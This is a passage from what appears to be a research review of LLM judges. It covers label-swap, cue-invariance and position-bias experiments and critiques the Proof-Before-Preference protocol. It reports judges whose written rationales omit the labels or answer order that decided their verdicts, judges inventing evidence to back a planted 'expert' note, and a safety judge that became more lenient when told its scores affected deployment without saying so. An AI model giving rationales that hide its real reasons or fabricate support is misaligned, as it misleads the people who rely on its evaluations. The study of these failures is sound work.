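The judges also often mentioned ethnicity labels that had little or no net effect on their verdicts. On ELI5, Gemma named the authors' supposed ethnicity in 25% of its rationales and Qwen in 46%, but their verdicts shifted by 0 and −3 points respectively. Equal numbers of changes in each direction would give a net shift of zero, but there is no sign that either judge favoured one group.

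*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) draws the same distinction between noticing a cue and using it. Its newer judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, described answers with citations as better supported or easier to verify in their rationales. Some rationales mentioned the citations even when the judge called a tie. These judges mentioned the cue, but a mention alone could not show whether it had affected the verdict.

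This makes the acknowledgement rate a weaker measure of honesty, and so does the way the two papers calculate it. Unlike most hint experiments, they divide by the total number of rationales, including those for pairs where the labels didn't change the verdict.

The choice of denominator doesn't matter when the acknowledgement rate is zero. At least 71 pairs of stories changed winner when Claude 3 Haiku saw the dates swapped, and neither rationale for any of those pairs named a date. Qwen's 74-point shift on education means that at least 74 pairs changed winner, and 13% of its 200 rationales, or 26, named the label. Even if those 26 all belonged to different changed pairs, at least 48 pairs (74 − 26) changed winner without either rationale mentioning the label.

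The calculation doesn't work for the exceptions on ELI5. Qwen mentioned the date in 114 of 200 rationales, and the winner changed in at least 32 pairs. Those mentions could include both rationales for every changed pair, or they could all come from pairs in which the date made no difference. The published rates therefore can't show whether Qwen mentioned the date when it affected the verdict.

Counting only changed verdicts would settle this, but it would also shrink the samples. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which measured acknowledgement in mathematics problems, had only 18 failures for one model and 19 for the other. With so few, one or two problems could move the rate by several percentage points. An experiment on judges with 100 pairs per condition would often have the same difficulty.

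Failing to mention a label is only one sign of an unfaithful explanation. Labels can also affect the explanation's wording, a separate effect that *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) set out to measure.

### Whether the labels are irrelevant

Some of the shift on ELI5 may be a sensible response to false information. Marioriyad and colleagues treat all the labels as irrelevant, but the judges could not detect that the labels were made up. A scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right than an unknown source. The prompt asked for the better response "considering correctness and clarity" and did not instruct the judge to ignore the labels, whereas Zheng and colleagues instructed their judges to disregard the assistants' names.

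That would justify the verdict but not the rationale, since a faithful rationale would have mentioned the date if it was a good reason to prefer an answer. The justification is also weaker for stories, where shifts were larger on average.

Other experiments support the claim that labels affect verdicts, and two of them treat the question of relevance more carefully. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used pairs of search results that human assessors had rated equally relevant to a query. They recorded which passage a model preferred, added a 1980 date to that passage and a 2025 date to the other, and asked again. They counted reversals pair by pair, so their figures are not net differences. On average, Llama 3 8B reversed 25% of its choices, Llama 3 70B reversed 21%, the small Qwen2.5 model reversed 12%, and the large one reversed 9%.

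Fang and colleagues did not test what happens when both passages get the same date, so some of those reversals could be instability. But in a separate test, they had seven models rank 100 passages after putting the oldest dates on the passages that had ranked highest. The top ten results became newer for every model, by an average of 0.8 to 4.8 years, which random changes can't easily explain. They did not collect rationales in either test.

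Naming a text's source can also change how models judge it. According to the University of Zurich's *LLM judgement*, four models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time when they assessed texts without a named source, but agreement dropped substantially when the researchers added fictional sources to the same texts.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, included a condition without labels and a group of human readers, two controls that the label-swap papers lack. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that tells one trivial story in 99 different styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. Thirteen AI judges then chose which version better matched the named style. They picked GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% when it was correctly labeled as AI-written, and 64.1% when the labels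 were swapped and it was presented as human-written. The gap between the two labeled conditions was 34.3 points for the AI judges and 13.7 points for the 556 human readers.

One of the styles was the lipogram, which avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e", so anyone can check whether a text follows the rule. GPT-4's attempt contained nine e's. The AI judges chose this faulty version in 11 of 38 runs with correct labels and in 23 of 36 with reversed labels, while human readers became less likely to choose it when the labels were reversed. GPT-4o Mini defended the faulty text for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'", a rationale that is false as well as incomplete. Haverals and Martin don't report how often the judges acknowledged the labels.

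### Reasons that come after the verdict

The format of the judge's output limits what the label-swap experiments can show about reasoning. Marioriyad and colleagues asked the judge for the number of the selected response, then a brief reason. A language model writes its output from left to right, so a judge that followed this format chose the winner before writing its reason, and the written reason could not have influenced the verdict.

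The prompt also encouraged the judges to leave the label out. Its instructions were to consider correctness and clarity, then briefly explain why the response was better, so a judge that followed them closely would write a sentence about correctness or clarity. A longer rationale might have included the date, so Zaman and Srivastava's point about incomplete explanations applies here to some extent.

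Even so, the experiments are good evidence about rationales in this format. Someone reading GPT-4o's reasons would have found no sign that dates affected its verdicts, although the winner changed in at least 30 of 100 pairs. The experiments are much weaker evidence about judges that write their reasons first, as in Zheng and colleagues' prompt. Newer models have also replaced all the judges tested, none of which wrote a long chain of thought for the researchers to examine.

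### Judges that reason first

Three experiments come closer to testing reasoning judges, but none swaps the labels on two answers and counts how often the judge mentions the labels when its verdict changes. Their results conflict, partly because they use different cues.

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 with statements such as "90% of people believe option A is better", always in support of the wrong answer. On one set of 100 preference pairs, the model's accuracy fell from 73% to 37%, even though it reasons before giving a verdict.

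The judge sometimes cited the label openly in its chain of thought. In one case that Wang and colleagues summarise, the judge compares two nearly identical answers and notes that 90% of people prefer A. It treats this as a sign that it has missed something, finds that A gives more context, and concludes that A is better, "aligning with majority preference". In another, the judge questions a claim about Russian serfs but is reluctant to contradict the Harvard professor who supposedly made it. These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how often such cases occur. Because the prompt asked for only a letter as the final answer, these admissions appeared only in the chain of thought.

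Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, reached the opposite result with a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1. Their judge decided whether responses were safe, and the cue was a sentence about the consequences of its scores, such as that low-scoring models would be retrained. The largest effect came from a sentence about high-scoring models reaching millions of users. With it in the prompt, the judge called 23.3% of one group of subtly harmful responses unsafe, down from 33.1%. A keyword search of 4,560 chains of thought found no mention of any such consequences.

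Both parts of this finding need caution. The 9.8-point drop was the largest that Gupta and colleagues report from their two safety collections, where this judge's average shift was only 2 to 3 points. The absence of keywords is suspicious because the list included ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which a judge could easily use when discussing harmful advice, whatever it had read about retraining. An exact zero over thousands of texts may mean that the search did not work properly. Having a person read a sample of the texts would be more convincing.

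*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence about recent models. The researchers tested four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, that could run code, open files and query databases to check another model's work. They ran each judge three times on a task and took the majority verdict. They then added a false note saying that a "domain expert" had reached the opposite verdict, and ran the judge three more times. Repeating the runs made it less likely that a change in verdict was due to chance. Programs that tested the finished work determined the correct verdict.

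The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. Its content mattered more than its presence, since a note that named a source but made no claim had about as much effect as an irrelevant note of the same length. Giving Sonnet 4.6 a one-line instruction to distrust earlier reviews reduced its rate of harmful changes from 18% to 5%, but also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%.

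Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models compare each changed run with the original and classify what went wrong, but they did not count mentions of the note. In 67% to 75% of the harmful changes for the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion in its own words, and then gave the verdict in the note. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved successfully but still gave the work a failing verdict. Opus 4.7 was both a judge and a member of the panel, so these percentages are not fully independent.

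A careful reader could catch that kind of error, because the findings contradict the verdict. The other two judges, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, more often stopped searching early or invented evidence that supported the note. An invented fault makes the rationale agree with the verdict, so a reader would have to check the work itself to see that the fault wasn't there.

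## Explanations that change while the verdict stays the same

A label can also change a judge's rationale without changing its verdict. In a hypothetical example, a judge prefers the same summary each time, but praises its "natural flow" when it is labeled as written by a person and its "systematic coverage" when it is labeled as written by a program. Neither rationale mentions the label and both fit the verdict, so only someone who compared them would notice the label's effect.

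*Faithful or Fabricated?*, by Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, makes that comparison. Its standard is cue invariance, which means that changing a label while the texts stay fixed should move neither the verdict nor the rationale. With X for the texts, C for the labels, r for the verdict and e for the rationale, the two conditions are:

- Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)
- E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

Under the first condition, the labels the judge sees do not change the probability of any verdict. Under the second, they do not change the average value of φ, which is any measurable property of the rationale, such as how closely its wording resembles a label. The label-swap experiments violated the first condition because the verdicts shifted. The second condition covers more than an acknowledgement rate does, because a label can change the emphasis of a rationale that never names it.

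### Five ways to label a pair

Tapwal and colleagues had judges compare two summaries of the same document under five conditions.

- **Blind:** the summaries have no labels.
- **Truth:** summary 1 has the label "LLM", for a language model, and summary 2 has "TradML", for older software that builds a summary out of sentences from the document.
- **Flip:** the two labels trade places.
- **Placebo:** the summaries have credible-looking badges that carry no information.
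- **Reveal-After:** the judge decides with the reversed labels, then sees the correct ones and decides again.

Judges almost always preferred a language model's summary to one by the older software, so a tester could not use such pairs to tell whether a judge favoured the label or the better text. For most experiments, the researchers therefore had one language model write both summaries, with the same content in different words. Two people checked 100 of these pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. One of the two "true" labels in each pair is false, because a language model also wrote the summary labelled "TradML".

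The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each compared 1,000 pairs under three prompts. The plain prompt asked for a verdict and a brief explanation. A criterion-guided prompt also told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third, Proof-Before-Preference, is the researchers' proposed remedy, and it has four steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary for each of the four criteria, quoting the passage that supports each note. It may not state a preference.
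2. The notes are now locked, so the judge may not edit them or add evidence.
3. Using only the notes, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
4. It combines the scores with equal weights, ranks the summaries, and justifies the ranking in one sentence that refers to the notes.

The lock should prevent post-hoc justification, since a judge that has not yet chosen a winner cannot pick evidence to suit its choice.

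### Verdicts before and after a correction

After the researchers corrected the reversed labels, judges changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts under the plain prompt, between 76% and 82% under the criterion-guided prompt, and between 5% and 22% under Proof-Before-Preference. The first three columns of figures below show how often summary 1 won under the plain prompt.

| Judge | No labels | "True" labels | Reversed labels | Changed after correction, plain | Changed after correction, Proof-Before-Preference |
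|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 85% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 78% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 83% | 18% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 15% |

Adding labels moved verdicts 29 to 49 points towards summary 1, which was labelled "LLM". If this shift reflected a preference for language models, reversing the labels should have moved verdicts towards summary 2. Comparing the two ways of assigning the labels, as Marioriyad and colleagues did, gives a shift of 20 points for Gemma, 10 for Llama and zero for the other three judges. Those three responded to the presence of labels but showed no net preference for either one. Labels may have made them favour whichever summary came first, although Tapwal and colleagues say they randomised the order. The reversal may also not have worked as intended,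 because some of the paper's descriptions of the reversed condition still give summary 1 the "LLM" label.

Mistral chose summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs with the "true" labels and in all 1,000 with the reversed ones. But when it saw the reversed labels first and then received the true ones as a correction, it abandoned summary 1 in 76% of pairs. A preference between the labels can't explain this, because Mistral always chose summary 1 when it saw the true labels from the start. It may have taken the correction as a sign that its first verdict was wrong.

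A control that asked the judge to decide again without correcting anything would have helped to settle this. Dutta and Moharir (2026) ran one in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, using GPT-4o and its smaller version. Repeating the original prompt changed 2 of 200 verdicts and a neutral request to reconsider changed none, while a challenge in favour of the losing answer changed 49%. When they chose which answer to favour without regard to the first verdict, challenges still changed 19.4% of verdicts, with no net movement towards the favoured answer.

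Newer judges have the same weakness. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on items chosen because judges were likely to be uncertain about them. Trivial changes to the prompt altered 2% to 9% of verdicts, and scripted pushback altered 25% to 71%. The 76% to 85% in Tapwal and colleagues' experiment probably also reflects how easily a small judge changes its verdict on a near-tie, so it is a poor measure of how much the label influences the judge.

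### Why Proof-Before-Preference held steady

Judges using Proof-Before-Preference called a tie in 82% to 94% of pairs, regardless of the labels. These ties were usually correct according to the two human annotators, and they left few preferences that a correction could overturn. The scoring method encourages ties because two similar summaries can easily get the same total from whole-number scores. Judges using the plain prompt never called a tie in 20,000 verdicts. The printed version of that prompt offers "Tie" as an option, but the paper says elsewhere that these judges could not abstain, so part of the gap may come from whether judges were allowed to call a tie.

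The criterion-guided prompt is a fairer comparison because judges did call ties under it. Without labels, Mistral called 710 ties under that prompt and 824 under Proof-Before-Preference. With the "true" labels, it called only 76 ties under the criterion-guided prompt but 825 under Proof-Before-Preference. The other judges followed the same pattern, which is the best evidence in the paper that Proof-Before-Preference does something useful.

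A judge that always called a tie would also be perfectly invariant, but it would be useless. Tapwal and colleagues don't report how well Proof-Before-Preference picks the winner when one summary is clearly better. The protocol also doesn't hide the labels while the judge writes its notes, so a label could influence which passages the judge quotes, and the lock would then preserve the bias. The results show little sign of this, but the summaries in each pair were so similar that there was little reason to prefer either one.

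A stricter lock lowered agreement with human preferences in Singh's (2026) *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 wrote evidence about two answers in one call, then chose a winner in a second call that contained only the evidence. Agreement fell by 4.3 points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT-5, compared with a single call that asked for evidence but kept the answers in view. Singh suggests that the written evidence left out distinctions that the judge could no longer recover. In Tapwal and colleagues' printed prompt, the document and both summaries remain visible during scoring, so the lock is only an instruction. That may prevent this loss of information, but it also means that the judge can score without following the instruction.

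### How much the rationale changed

To test the second condition, Tapwal and colleagues took pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict with and without labels, and compared the two rationales. They turned each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and took the cosine of the angle between the two. The cosine is 1 when embeddings point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their measure of explanation drift is:

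drift = (1 − cosine) / 2

Average drift was between 0.75 and 0.81 for all the judges, which the researchers read as substantial rewriting behind an unchanged verdict.

Those figures are hard to believe under the printed formula, because a drift of 0.75 means a cosine of −0.5. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, found that the average cosine between random pairs of texts was above zero in all 19 embedding models measured. Unrelated texts would therefore have an average drift below 0.5, and two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should be more alike than unrelated texts. Tapwal and colleagues may have calculated drift differently. They don't name their embedding model, so the figures are difficult to check.

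Even a plausible figure would need a baseline for ordinary rewording. The judges always picked the most probable next word, so an identical prompt should produce an identical rationale, but any addition to the prompt can change the wording. The uninformative badge is the closest to a control. Drift was about as high with it as with the other labels, which is consistent with the labels' meaning having no effect.

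Other experiments give a rough idea of normal variation. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) put the same questions about one paper to a DeepSeek model eight times. For questions that required a justification, the average cosine between answers was 0.551, a drift of about 0.22. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven companies' models rate the tone of the same earnings calls. The average cosine between their justifications was 0.69, a drift of about 0.16. Cosines from different embedding models aren't strictly comparable, so a proper baseline has to come from the same experiment. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) includes one. It compares the short reasons from separate runs of the same model and from different models, and repeats the analysis with four measures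 of similarity.

Tapwal and colleagues also counted how often a rationale's embedding was closer to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other one. Mistral had the highest share, about 43%, and three judges had 10% or less. A rationale unrelated to either label could be closer to the favoured label's description half the time, so 43% is weak evidence that the labels shaped the wording.

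### Padding and a confident tone

Someone who knows that a label is irrelevant can remove it, but length and tone are part of the answer itself, so a protocol that resists their influence would be more valuable than one that resists the influence of labels. Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text and, in a separate test, rewrote one in a more assertive tone without changing its facts. The table gives the range across the five judges.

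| Prompt | Shift towards padded summary (points) | Shift towards confident summary (points) | Anchoring score, padding | Drift, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4–11 | 4–11 | 0.35–0.70 | 0.14–0.18 |
| Criterion-guided | 9–14 | 8–14 | 0.90–0.97 | 0.22–0.28 |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0.00–0.18 | 0.08–0.11 |

The criterion-guided prompt did worst, even though conciseness was one of its four criteria and judges should have marked summaries down for padding. The researchers suggest that, for the confident tone, the criteria led judges to give too much credit for fluency and authority.

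This result provides little evidence about whether reasoning before a verdict helps. The paper describes the criterion-guided judge as writing notes and scores first, but the printed prompt lists the criteria and then asks for the verdict, followed by two to four sentences of explanation. It leaves no place for notes, so the judge gives its verdict before any reasons, as it does under the plain prompt.

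The anchoring score also exaggerates the difference between prompts. Let F, O and T be the increases in the share of verdicts for the favoured summary, the other summary and a tie, with any decrease counted as zero. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is:

anchoring score = F / (F + O + T)

Because this is a ratio, it doesn't reflect how many verdicts moved, and the shifts in points are more informative. With the "true" labels, Proof-Before-Preference moved Qwen by 1 point towards the favoured summary and 0.3 points towards the other, for a score of 0.010 / 0.013 ≈ 0.77. The plain prompt moved Qwen by 29 points and scored 1.00. When a judge never calls a tie, any gain for one summary is a loss for the other, so the score must be close to either 0 or 1. Even a one-point shift towards the favoured summary would then score about 1.00.

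Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they report no confidence intervals. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error for a single share is about 3 points at most, so chance can't explain the gap between 5–22% and 76–85%, though it could explain some of the smaller differences in the padding test. Contradictions between the paper's results are a more serious problem. With reversed labels, the raw counts show Mistral moving 45 points towards summary 1 under the plain prompt, but a separate breakdown of the shifts shows it moving 25 points towards summary 2.

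### Invariance without faithfulness

A trustworthy judge's verdicts must not change with irrelevant labels, because otherwise they partly measure the labels. But a judge does need to respond to labels it has been asked to check. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), judges had to check labels on pairs of database records, and changing the label moved their scores by more than 2 points in 53% to 99% of pairs. The strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was the most sensitive.

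A rationale can pass the test without being faithful. A judge that always chose the longer summary and called it "more thorough", as in the basil example, would pass. A judge that wrote "I chose summary 1 because a language model wrote it" would break both conditions, but its rationale would be faithful if the statement were true.

Tapwal and colleagues call cue invariance necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. Their formal definition of faithfulness requires that, for given texts, knowing the rationale does not change the probability of the verdict. This would not be a better test, because a judge that wrote the same empty sentence every time would pass, and a judge whose reasoning decided close cases could fail.

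Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object more broadly to tests that only compare a model's outputs. They argue that these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because a model could produce its answer and its explanation by different internal processes and still be consistent. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that when a change to the input changes the output, the tester has learned that the model's reasoning depends on that input. The reply is right about positive results, since a judge whose verdict changes with a label does depend on that label. But the objection is right about negative results, because if the verdict doesn't change, the tester has ruled out one influence and still doesn't know what produced the verdict.

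## Position bias in judges that reason before deciding

To test for bias from labels or padding, testers have to add them to the prompt, but every comparison already puts one answer first. Swapping the answers changes only their order, so a judge that decides by content should pick the same text both times.

### Two rationales for opposite verdicts

If a judge compares answers A and B in both orders and picks whichever comes first, it writes one rationale for preferring A and another for preferring B. The answers are the same both times, so their content cannot explain the change in verdict. If chance cannot explain it either, the order caused it, and a rationale that cites only content omits something the verdict depended on. As with swapped labels, this can be shown without knowing which answer is correct.

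When a judge changes its verdict because the answers were swapped, its two rationales need not contradict each other. The judge might call A more accurate in one run and B clearer in the other, and both claims could be right. It then gave more weight to accuracy in one run and to clarity in the other, and neither rationale explains the change. Even if careful readers would reach one of the two verdicts, the rationale for that verdict is incomplete, because the judge would have decided the other way if the answers had come in the other order.

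Like length in the basil example, the order of the answers could determine the verdict before the judge starts reasoning, or it could influence the reasoning itself. For instance, the judge might treat the first answer as the standard and list every way the second differs from it as a fault. Swapping the answers cannot show which of these happened, or which parts of the model, such as particular attention heads, are responsible for the bias.

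The claim that rationales omit order is inferred from the verdicts, not from a count of what the rationales mention, but it has some support. In the business etiquette example, GPT-4 called whichever answer came first "more detailed", and models in the "always (A)" experiment did not mention the pattern they followed. Prompts also discourage judges from admitting that order influenced them. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, used a prompt that told judges to "avoid any position biases", so a judge that gave order as its reason would be admitting that it had disobeyed.

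### Subtracting the noise

A judge that samples its words can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so a single reversal may be luck. In an invented example, a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders:

- The same text wins both times in 60 pairs.
- The answer in first place wins both times in 34 pairs.
- The answer in second place wins both times in 6 pairs.

The winner therefore changes in 40 pairs. To estimate the noise, the tester runs the original order again, and the winner changes in 12 pairs. Subtracting these leaves 40 − 12 = 28 reversals that chance does not account for.

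The direction of the reversals provides a check. Noise should favour first and second place equally, so 12 noisy reversals should split 6 and 6. Removing them leaves 34 − 6 = 28 reversals in favour of first place, the same number as before. If the judge cited only content in those 28 pairs, then 56 rationales, two per pair, omit a factor that decided the verdict. The tester knows roughly how many rationales are affected, but would have to run each order several more times to identify which of the 34 pairs they belong to.

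Real judges can be quite noisy. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers of similar quality, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict. Two single runs give different verdicts more often than this, because either one can be in the minority. If a share m of the verdicts is in the minority and there are no ties, two runs differ with probability 2m(1 − m), which is 23.5% when m is 0.136.

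That 23.5% probably overestimates pure noise. The instability was concentrated in a minority of the pairs, which lowers the average chance of disagreement. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so position bias may have caused some of the changes. A tester can estimate the noise to subtract by repeating runs with the answers in the same order.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, worked out how many reversals noise could produce. Suppose a judge prefers one text and picks it with probability p on each run, whatever the order. Suppose another judge ignores the texts and picks whichever comes first with probability q. Their chances of reversing are:

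- noise only = 2p(1 − p), which is never above 50%
- position only = q² + (1 − q)², which is never below 50%

The researchers then had judges from four families of open models compare answers to 194 prompts in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. The winner changed in 55.4% of pairs. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen. Noise of this kind cannot explain Gemma's rate. A judge that chose by position alone would match it by picking the first answer about 88% of the time. Awuni and colleagues note that the rates for Llama and Qwen could come from either noise or a milder position bias.

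The overall figures for the four judges imply that almost all the reversals favoured the first answer, whereas noise would have split them evenly. If F is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the first answer in both orders, and S the share in which it chose the second in both, then the first answer won a share 1/2 + (F − S)/2 of all verdicts. That share was 77.8%, so F − S is about 55.6%. The total reversal rate, F + S, was 55.4%, so S must be close to zero, allowing for ties and rounding. Since S is an average over the four judges and cannot be negative for any of them, each judge's S must also be small, and noise is unlikely to explain most of the reversals by Llama or Qwen.

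Awuni and colleagues do not say whether their judges wrote reasons before deciding, so their figures show how strong position bias can be but not how reasoning affects it.

A tester who can read the model's probabilities can separate position from content within a single pair. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this for choices between investment portfolios. Let u be the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that the model picks the first option, and u′ the same quantity after the options trade places:

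- content part = (u − u′)/2
- position part = (u + u′)/2

If u is 3 and u′ is 1, the content part is 1 and the position part is 2. The option listed first wins in both orders, even though the model prefers one of the portfolios for its content.

Buchanan and Foster also offered models two identical portfolios, so that any preference had to come from position or label. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored 0.000 and 0.009 on an index where 1 means that the model treats the two alike. All twelve models reliably chose a portfolio that had both a higher return and a lower risk than the other. Position had the most influence when the options were otherwise similar, as two good answers from similar language models often are. The models gave their choice in a single token without reasoning first, so the main results do not show whether reasoning would have helped.

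### Reasoning helps most when a judge can check the answer

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, report the clearest benefit from reasoning. They tested Qwen 3 4B, a small model with an optional reasoning mode, on answer pairs from RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is known to be better. The judge picked the same answer in both orders 83.4% of the time with reasoning off and 91.3% of the time with it on.

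The judge also became steadier when the researchers added a claim about majority opinion, an author's name, an author's demographic group or an irrelevant sentence. Across these tests and the order swap, consistency rose from 83–91% to 91–94%. The average for order hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | Same winner in both orders, reasoning off | Same winner, reasoning on | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on |
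|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 72.8% | 80.0% | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 88.9% | 93.4% | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Mathematics and code | 76.4% | 96.4% | 77.1% | 96.1% |

Mathematics and code account for nearly two-thirds of the average gain in consistency, and ordinary chat contributes nothing. A judge that works through a mathematics problem can find out which answer is correct, whichever order the answers appear in. Reasoning about two pieces of advice may not establish as firmly which is better.

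A judge can also be consistent and wrong. When its choice changes with the order of the answers, one of its two verdicts is right, so the pair counts as half correct. On the hard chat questions, this suggests that the judge with reasoning off picked the worse answer in both orders for about a quarter of the pairs, and swapping the order would not have caught those errors.

Some of the gain may be a reduction in noise. Jayarao and colleagues let the judge sample its words, at slightly different settings for the two modes, and report no repeat runs with the order unchanged. Their test with an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark that one assistant volunteers at an animal shelter, gives a rough baseline:

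| Change to the prompt | Verdicts changed, reasoning off | Verdicts changed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped order | 16.6% | 8.7% |
| Irrelevant sentence | 10.8% | 6.2% |
| Difference | 5.8 points | 2.5 points |

By this measure, more than half of the improvement came from the judge becoming more consistent overall, since the irrelevant sentence also changed fewer verdicts. The remaining effect of order still fell by more than half. The baseline is imperfect because the irrelevant sentence may have favoured one assistant in some cases, but the comparison suggests that reasoning reduced both noise and position bias in this model.

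Position bias also depends on the task in larger models. Wang, Lou and colleagues gave models chemistry questions with ten options. DeepSeek-R1 was right 92% of the time when the correct option came first and 91% when it came last, while its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, was right 57% and 37% of the time. Position affected R1 more when it had to choose which of two answers was better.

### Reasoning models still favour a position

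On four collections of preference pairs, R1 was more accurate when the better answer came last. Wang, Lou and colleagues concluded that reasoning models consistently favour the last option. V3 favoured it even more strongly:

| Collection | V3, better answer first | V3, better answer last | R1, better answer first | R1, better answer last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton | 39% | 93% | 60% | 85% |
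| Orca | 59% | 91% | 71% | 82% |
| Py | 61% | 93% | 76% | 79% |
| Truthy | 59% | 79% | 73% | 78% |

The average gap between the two positions was about 35 points for V3 and 11 for R1. R1's bias is therefore evidence that reasoning does not remove position bias, but poor evidence that reasoning causes it. The word "consistently" is also too strong, because the other reasoning model, a version of Llama 3.3 trained on R1's outputs, was 5 points more accurate on Orca when the better answer came first.

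Wang, Lou and colleagues suggest that the models learned from texts in which long reasoning leads up to a final answer, and so treat whatever comes later as a conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers. The DeepSeek models then favoured the later answer more. Testing a neutral phrase of the same length would have shown whether the phrase had to imitate reflection or whether any interruption would have the same effect. The explanation also fits poorly with V3's results on factual questions, where V3 did better when the correct option came first.

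Asking judges to reflect did not reliably reduce position bias. On the Truthy pairs, the average gap between the two positions for five models was 4 points. It was 6 points with an instruction to pay equal attention to every position, and 9 points with an instruction to check their own reasoning for bias. These increases may be too small to reflect real harm, but they don't support the idea that a judge can correct this bias by thinking about it.

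A judge can have a position bias even when it reads only one answer. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that choose a score from a rubric, a list describing what each score from 1 to 5 means. The researchers rearranged the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would then pick each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position 27.8% of the time, and Gemma-3-27B picked the last 31.4% of the time. Swapping two answers would not reveal this bias, because it comes from the order of the scores.

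The prompt asked these judges to write feedback before giving the score, and they still showed the bias. GPT-OSS also has a setting for reasoning effort. Xu and colleagues used chi-squared to measure how far the choices depart from an even spread, with values above 9.49 being statistically significant. On a set of stories, chi-squared for the smaller GPT-OSS model was 151 at low effort, 43 at medium and 58 at high.

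Chi-squared grows with the square of the bias, so these figures exaggerate the change. With the same number of verdicts at each setting, the bias was about 47% smaller at medium effort than at low effort and 38% smaller at high effort than at low, so going from medium to high did not reduce it further. Prompting six judges to check the rubric step by step reduced the average position effect by only 8%, while showing them two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by 34%.

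### The choice of measure can reverse the result

Wang, Zhang and Choi found that removing the chain of thought reduced one measure of position bias in every pairwise setting they tested with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. They used the probabilities the judge gave to each possible verdict to calculate an average verdict for each order of the two responses, then measured the difference between the two averages, rather than counting how often the verdict letter changed.

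They report this difference in two ways. Absolute error is the average size of the difference. Squared error is the average of its square, which gives extra weight to large differences. When GPT-4o had to name a winner, the results were:

| Pairs | Absolute error, with reasoning | Absolute error, without | Squared error, with reasoning | Squared error, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.086 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.037 |
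| MT-Bench | 0.108 | 0.132 | 0.100 | 0.056 |

On RewardBench, changing the order of the responses shifted the judges' verdicts by the same total amount with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the squared error was almost as large as the absolute error, which happens when nearly every difference is either zero or a complete reversal. Without reasoning, more verdicts shifted, but by smaller amounts. On MT-Bench, reasoning reduced the total shift but produced more extreme reversals.

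This probably happens because a chain of thought commits the judge to one conclusion. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's verdict probabilities was 0.002 with reasoning and 0.065 without it. After reasoning toward one answer, the model assigned almost no probability to the other.

A lower squared error does not imply fewer changed verdicts. Suppose that, over 100 pairs, a reasoning judge moves from certainty about one answer to certainty about the other in 8 pairs and never changes otherwise. A judge that answers directly moves from 60% for one answer to 40% in 20 pairs. Then:

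- reasoning judge: 8 changed winners, squared error = 8 × 1² / 100 = 0.08
- direct judge: 20 changed winners, squared error = 20 × 0.2² / 100 = 0.008

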